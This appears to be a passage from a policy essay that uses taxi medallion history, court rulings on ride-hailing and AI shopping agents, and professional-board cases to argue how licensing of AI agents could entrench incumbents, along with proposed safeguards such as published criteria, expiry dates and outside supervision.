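Ireland began restricting taxi licences in 1978. By 2000 a licence in Dublin cost about IR£90,000 (€114,000), and a booming economy had made cabs very hard to find.

The government tried to add cabs without hurting the owners by giving each of them a second licence. If the extra supply cut the price of a licence from £90,000 to £50,000, an owner's two licences would still be worth £100,000. Kay called the idea ingenious but thought it only eased the problem.

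Hackney drivers, who could take bookings but not pick up passengers in the street, challenged the plan. In October 2000 the High Court ruled that the minister had no power to limit the number of licences. It also found that reserving new ones for existing holders discriminated against citizens of other EU countries, because nearly all the holders were Irish. A month later, the government opened the trade to anyone who met the standards and paid £5,000, or much less for a wheelchair-accessible cab.

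The economist Sean Barrett studied the results of Irish taxi deregulation in *Regulatory Capture, Property Rights and Taxi Deregulation* (2003). The number of taxis roughly tripled within two years. Owners went on strike, blocked streets and sued for compensation, but the courts held that a licence holder takes the risk that the law will change. The state later made hardship payments of €3,000 to €15,000 to those worst affected.

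Dublin escaped Tullock's trap because a judge made the decision, and he did not need taxi drivers' votes. Politicians had left the limit in place for 22 years. Since 2010 Ireland has again restricted entry, issuing new taxi licences only for wheelchair-accessible vehicles. But a 2013 Act ended the sale of licences, so this restriction has not created another £90,000 asset.

### What the owners deserved

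Chicago's taxi companies argued that the city had taken their property when it let Uber compete under lighter rules. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2016, in an opinion by Judge Richard Posner. He accepted that a taxi medallion is property, but said it only gives its owner the right to operate a taxi, without protection from competition. Similarly, he noted, a licence to run a coffee shop does not entitle its owner to stop a tea shop from opening. He added that if licences did give owners that power, taxis might never have replaced the horse and buggy.

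Posner's reasoning is persuasive when a speculator bought the medallion from another owner, but less so when a driver bought it at the city's own auction after reading the city's advertisements. That driver relied on the government's promise to keep medallions scarce, even if no court would enforce it. If a government breaks such a promise without compensating the buyers, people may also trust its next promise less.

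But owners did not all have an equal claim. Someone who bought a medallion in 1980 and leased it out for 30 years had recovered her money many times over, while a driver who bought in 2014 had only the debt. Compensation should therefore depend on what an owner paid and still owes. New York's relief came close to this by cutting the debts of drivers and other small owners. The Australian state of Victoria used a cruder formula when it abolished its cap in 2017. It paid owners A$100,000 for their first licence and A$50,000 for each of up to three more. To help cover the cost, it introduced a levy of A$1 a trip, which at least charged the passengers who benefited from the new competition.

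### Slowing down the newcomer

Taxi owners who failed to keep ride-hailing out often pushed for rules that hampered it, as the railways had done with trucks. Law & Liberty's *How One Bad Regulation Creates Another* describes a Barcelona rule that made ride-hailing cars wait 15 minutes before responding to a request. Taxi drivers, who had blocked streets in protest, originally demanded an hour. A passenger whose car was three minutes away had to wait at least 15 minutes and got nothing in return.

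In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered another Barcelona rule, which allowed one ride-hailing licence for every 30 taxi licences. It held that cities may restrict ride-hailing to manage traffic or protect the environment, but not to keep the taxi trade profitable.

Protection is harder to recognise when it resembles a safety rule. With few exceptions, ride-hailing drivers who pick up passengers in New York State need a New York driving licence. A driver from Connecticut may take a passenger to a New York airport but can't pick one up for the trip home. New York lets the same driver use all its roads, which weakens any argument that the rule keeps out dangerous drivers. Law & Liberty points out that a state worried about safety would set safety conditions and accept any driver who met them.

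That test is useful for judging the current campaigns against driverless taxis. In 2025 Boston city councillors, with support from the Teamsters union, proposed requiring a human safety operator in every driverless car. In January 2026 New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing driverless taxis outside New York City. Taxi drivers' representatives opposed the plan, and she withdrew it the next month for lack of support in the legislature.

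A driverless taxi with a paid operator inside costs at least as much to run as an ordinary one. Requiring an operator makes sense during a trial, and California requires one for the first 50,000 test miles. If a city kept the requirement no matter how safe the cars proved to be, it would be protecting jobs. Many people would support that, especially for drivers still paying off medallions. But a city could help the drivers openly with a levy on driverless trips that paid for their debts or retraining.

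The newcomers also learned to lobby. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other app companies spent more than $200 million on a California ballot measure that let them avoid treating their drivers as employees. AI companies are likely to defend their position just as hard.

### Large AI companies

An AI company can gain from a strict licence without lobbying for a cap, because the cost of complying may keep out smaller competitors. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Drug companies must prove that a new drug is safe and effective, which large firms can afford far more easily than small innovators. The American banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the market. Neither example shows that the rules were a mistake, since safer drugs may be worth some loss of competition.

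A company that already has millions of users would gain most from a grandfather clause, which exempts existing products from a new requirement. If current agents could keep working while others had to be tested first, the law would burden only new agents. Users would gain little, because the agents they already relied on would remain untested.

Stigler observed, however, that small companies tend to have more influence in politics than in the market. When the United States rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, and the largest got 3.8%. Legislators might similarly exempt start-ups from an agent licence. That would help competition, but it could also exempt the companies with the least money to compensate users.

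### Platforms that shut agents out

Platforms can exclude agents without any licensing law. An order in March 2026 barred Perplexity's shopping agent from users' Amazon accounts, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted it on 4 August.

Amazon had relied on the main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids unauthorised access. Perplexity's agent works inside Comet, a web browser on the user's own computer. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon and that the agent was her tool. He added that Amazon's reading of the law could have exposed ordinary users to criminal liability. Amazon asked for reconsideration, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's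 *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The decision protects some agents better than others. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns that a provider runs a greater risk if its own servers contact the shop directly. The decision concerns a temporary order, so Amazon could still win at trial with better evidence. Smith noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

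Amazon has since turned to contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on 21 September. Amazon had just blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, and begun telling Muse's users that unauthorised agents violate its conditions of use. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency.

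Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It complains that Muse does not identify itself and seems to store customers' passwords. Meta says Muse can use a password without seeing it. Perplexity accused Amazon of using its market dominance to stifle competition, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2025).

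A shop has a reasonable interest in knowing when it is dealing with software. But an agent that identifies itself is easy to block, so Amazon's policy rewards agents that hide. Amazon's other complaint, that agents bypass its personalised product pages, has little to do with security. Amazon also has its own shopping agent. In the Perplexity case, only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that site was not Amazon's.

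A licence that merely allowed a provider to operate would not limit this power. The licence could even strengthen it, if a platform could admit its business partners and reject everyone else as insufficiently vetted. The right of access in Warner's bill is therefore at least as important for competition as the register.

### Professional boards and certifiers

Many American licensing boards consist mainly of people who practise the profession they regulate. Dentists made up most of North Carolina's dental board. When beauticians and kiosks in shopping centres began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged, the board sent at least 47 letters telling them and others to stop. The FTC sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against the board in 2015. States can normally restrict competition without breaking antitrust law. But the court held that a board controlled by active members of the trade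 shares this immunity only if the state actively supervises it.

AI agents will put more boards in the dentists' position. Doctors lose some paid work when software renews a prescription, so the Utah Medical Licensing Board's request to suspend Doctronic served its members' interests. The request could still be right, since doctors are also the people most likely to notice a dangerous refill. But the board's financial interest is a reason to let someone else decide, as Utah did when state officials considered the board's objections and refused to suspend Doctronic.

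Private certifiers have a different conflict of interest, because they usually depend on fees from the companies they assess. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade mortgage securities and could choose whichever agency gave the highest grades. Many securities with top grades later defaulted. An AI provider could look for a lenient certifier in the same way.

Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. To test a remedy, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, worked with the state regulator to assign auditors at random to some plants, pay them from a central fund and recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited cut emissions. The FTC could assign certifiers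 to AI providers in much the same way and pay for it with a standard fee.

### Governments with wide discretion

Licensing also gives governments power over companies, and recent American controls on AI models show that this may require little law. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) says the United States now has a licensing system in practice. A June executive order called for a "voluntary framework" in which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

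In November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Officials may have good reasons to keep details of a dangerous capability secret. But if they also keep the test criteria secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a company failed a safety test or offended someone in government. Companies then have a strong reason to stay on good terms with officials, regardless of what their models can do.

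A register at the FTC would have clearer rules but would still be open to political pressure. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's authority to dismiss the commissioners of independent agencies. Goodman warns that the registration requirement in Warner's bill may depend on more independence than the FTC now has. For instance, a president could press the agency to deregister a provider whose agents steered shoppers away from an ally's store.

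Independent agencies can be captured too. The airline board that admitted no new trunk carriers for decades was independent. A president who answers to voters can sometimes overrule a commission that has grown too close to its industry. The better protection is to give both the president and the commission less discretion, by setting the grounds for refusing a license in law and letting rejected providers appeal to a court.

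### Testing the safeguards

London doesn't cap the number of taxis, so scarcity hasn't made licences there worth a million pounds, but the taxi trade still sought protection from Uber. In 2015 Transport for London proposed a five-minute minimum wait for private hire cars, a milder version of Barcelona's rule, and dropped it in January 2016 after public opposition. Slow licensing can also restrict numbers when the law sets no cap. If providers submit 60 agents each year and the regulator can test only 20, the backlog grows by 40 a year and existing providers benefit from the shortage. A deadline for decisions would prevent this if any provider still waiting when it passed received a provisional licence with a low spending limit.

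Ireland's ban on selling licences stopped the limit on licences from putting another generation of buyers into debt, but a resale ban doesn't remove the scarcity. After New York paused new ride-hailing licences in 2018, drivers without a licensed car had to rent one, so the benefit went to rental companies. A company licence is also easy to sell indirectly, because a buyer can acquire the whole company. In finance, Britain addresses this by requiring the regulator's approval before anyone takes control of an authorised firm.

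The regulator should have to license every provider that meets published criteria, and to give written reasons when it refuses. This would have prevented the dispute about what Anthropic's models had to do to return to the market. But precise criteria can favour the companies that help to write them. If the law required a type of log that only one company's software produced, every other provider would have to buy that software or redesign its agents. Criteria should therefore specify results, such as the rate of wrong payments, and leave the method to the provider.

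**Expiry dates.** A two-year licence that earns $50,000 a year is worth at most about $93,000 to a buyer who discounts at 5%. But if renewal is automatic, its value rises back to $1 million, as happened with medallions. The holder should therefore have to meet the current standard at each renewal. However, frequent renewals give the government more chances to put pressure on the company. A licence should stay in force during an appeal, as Uber's did in London, unless that would put users in urgent danger.

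**Outside supervision.** Under the North Carolina ruling, a supervisor must review the substance of a board's decision, be able to veto or change it, and not belong to the trade. The ruling applies only to state boards, so Congress would have to write similar conditions into any federal licence for agents. The supervisor could publish how many new providers apply, how long they wait and how many get a licence. If almost no newcomer had qualified in three years while users' complaints stayed the same, the legislature would have good reason to suspect that the licence was protecting existing licence holders.
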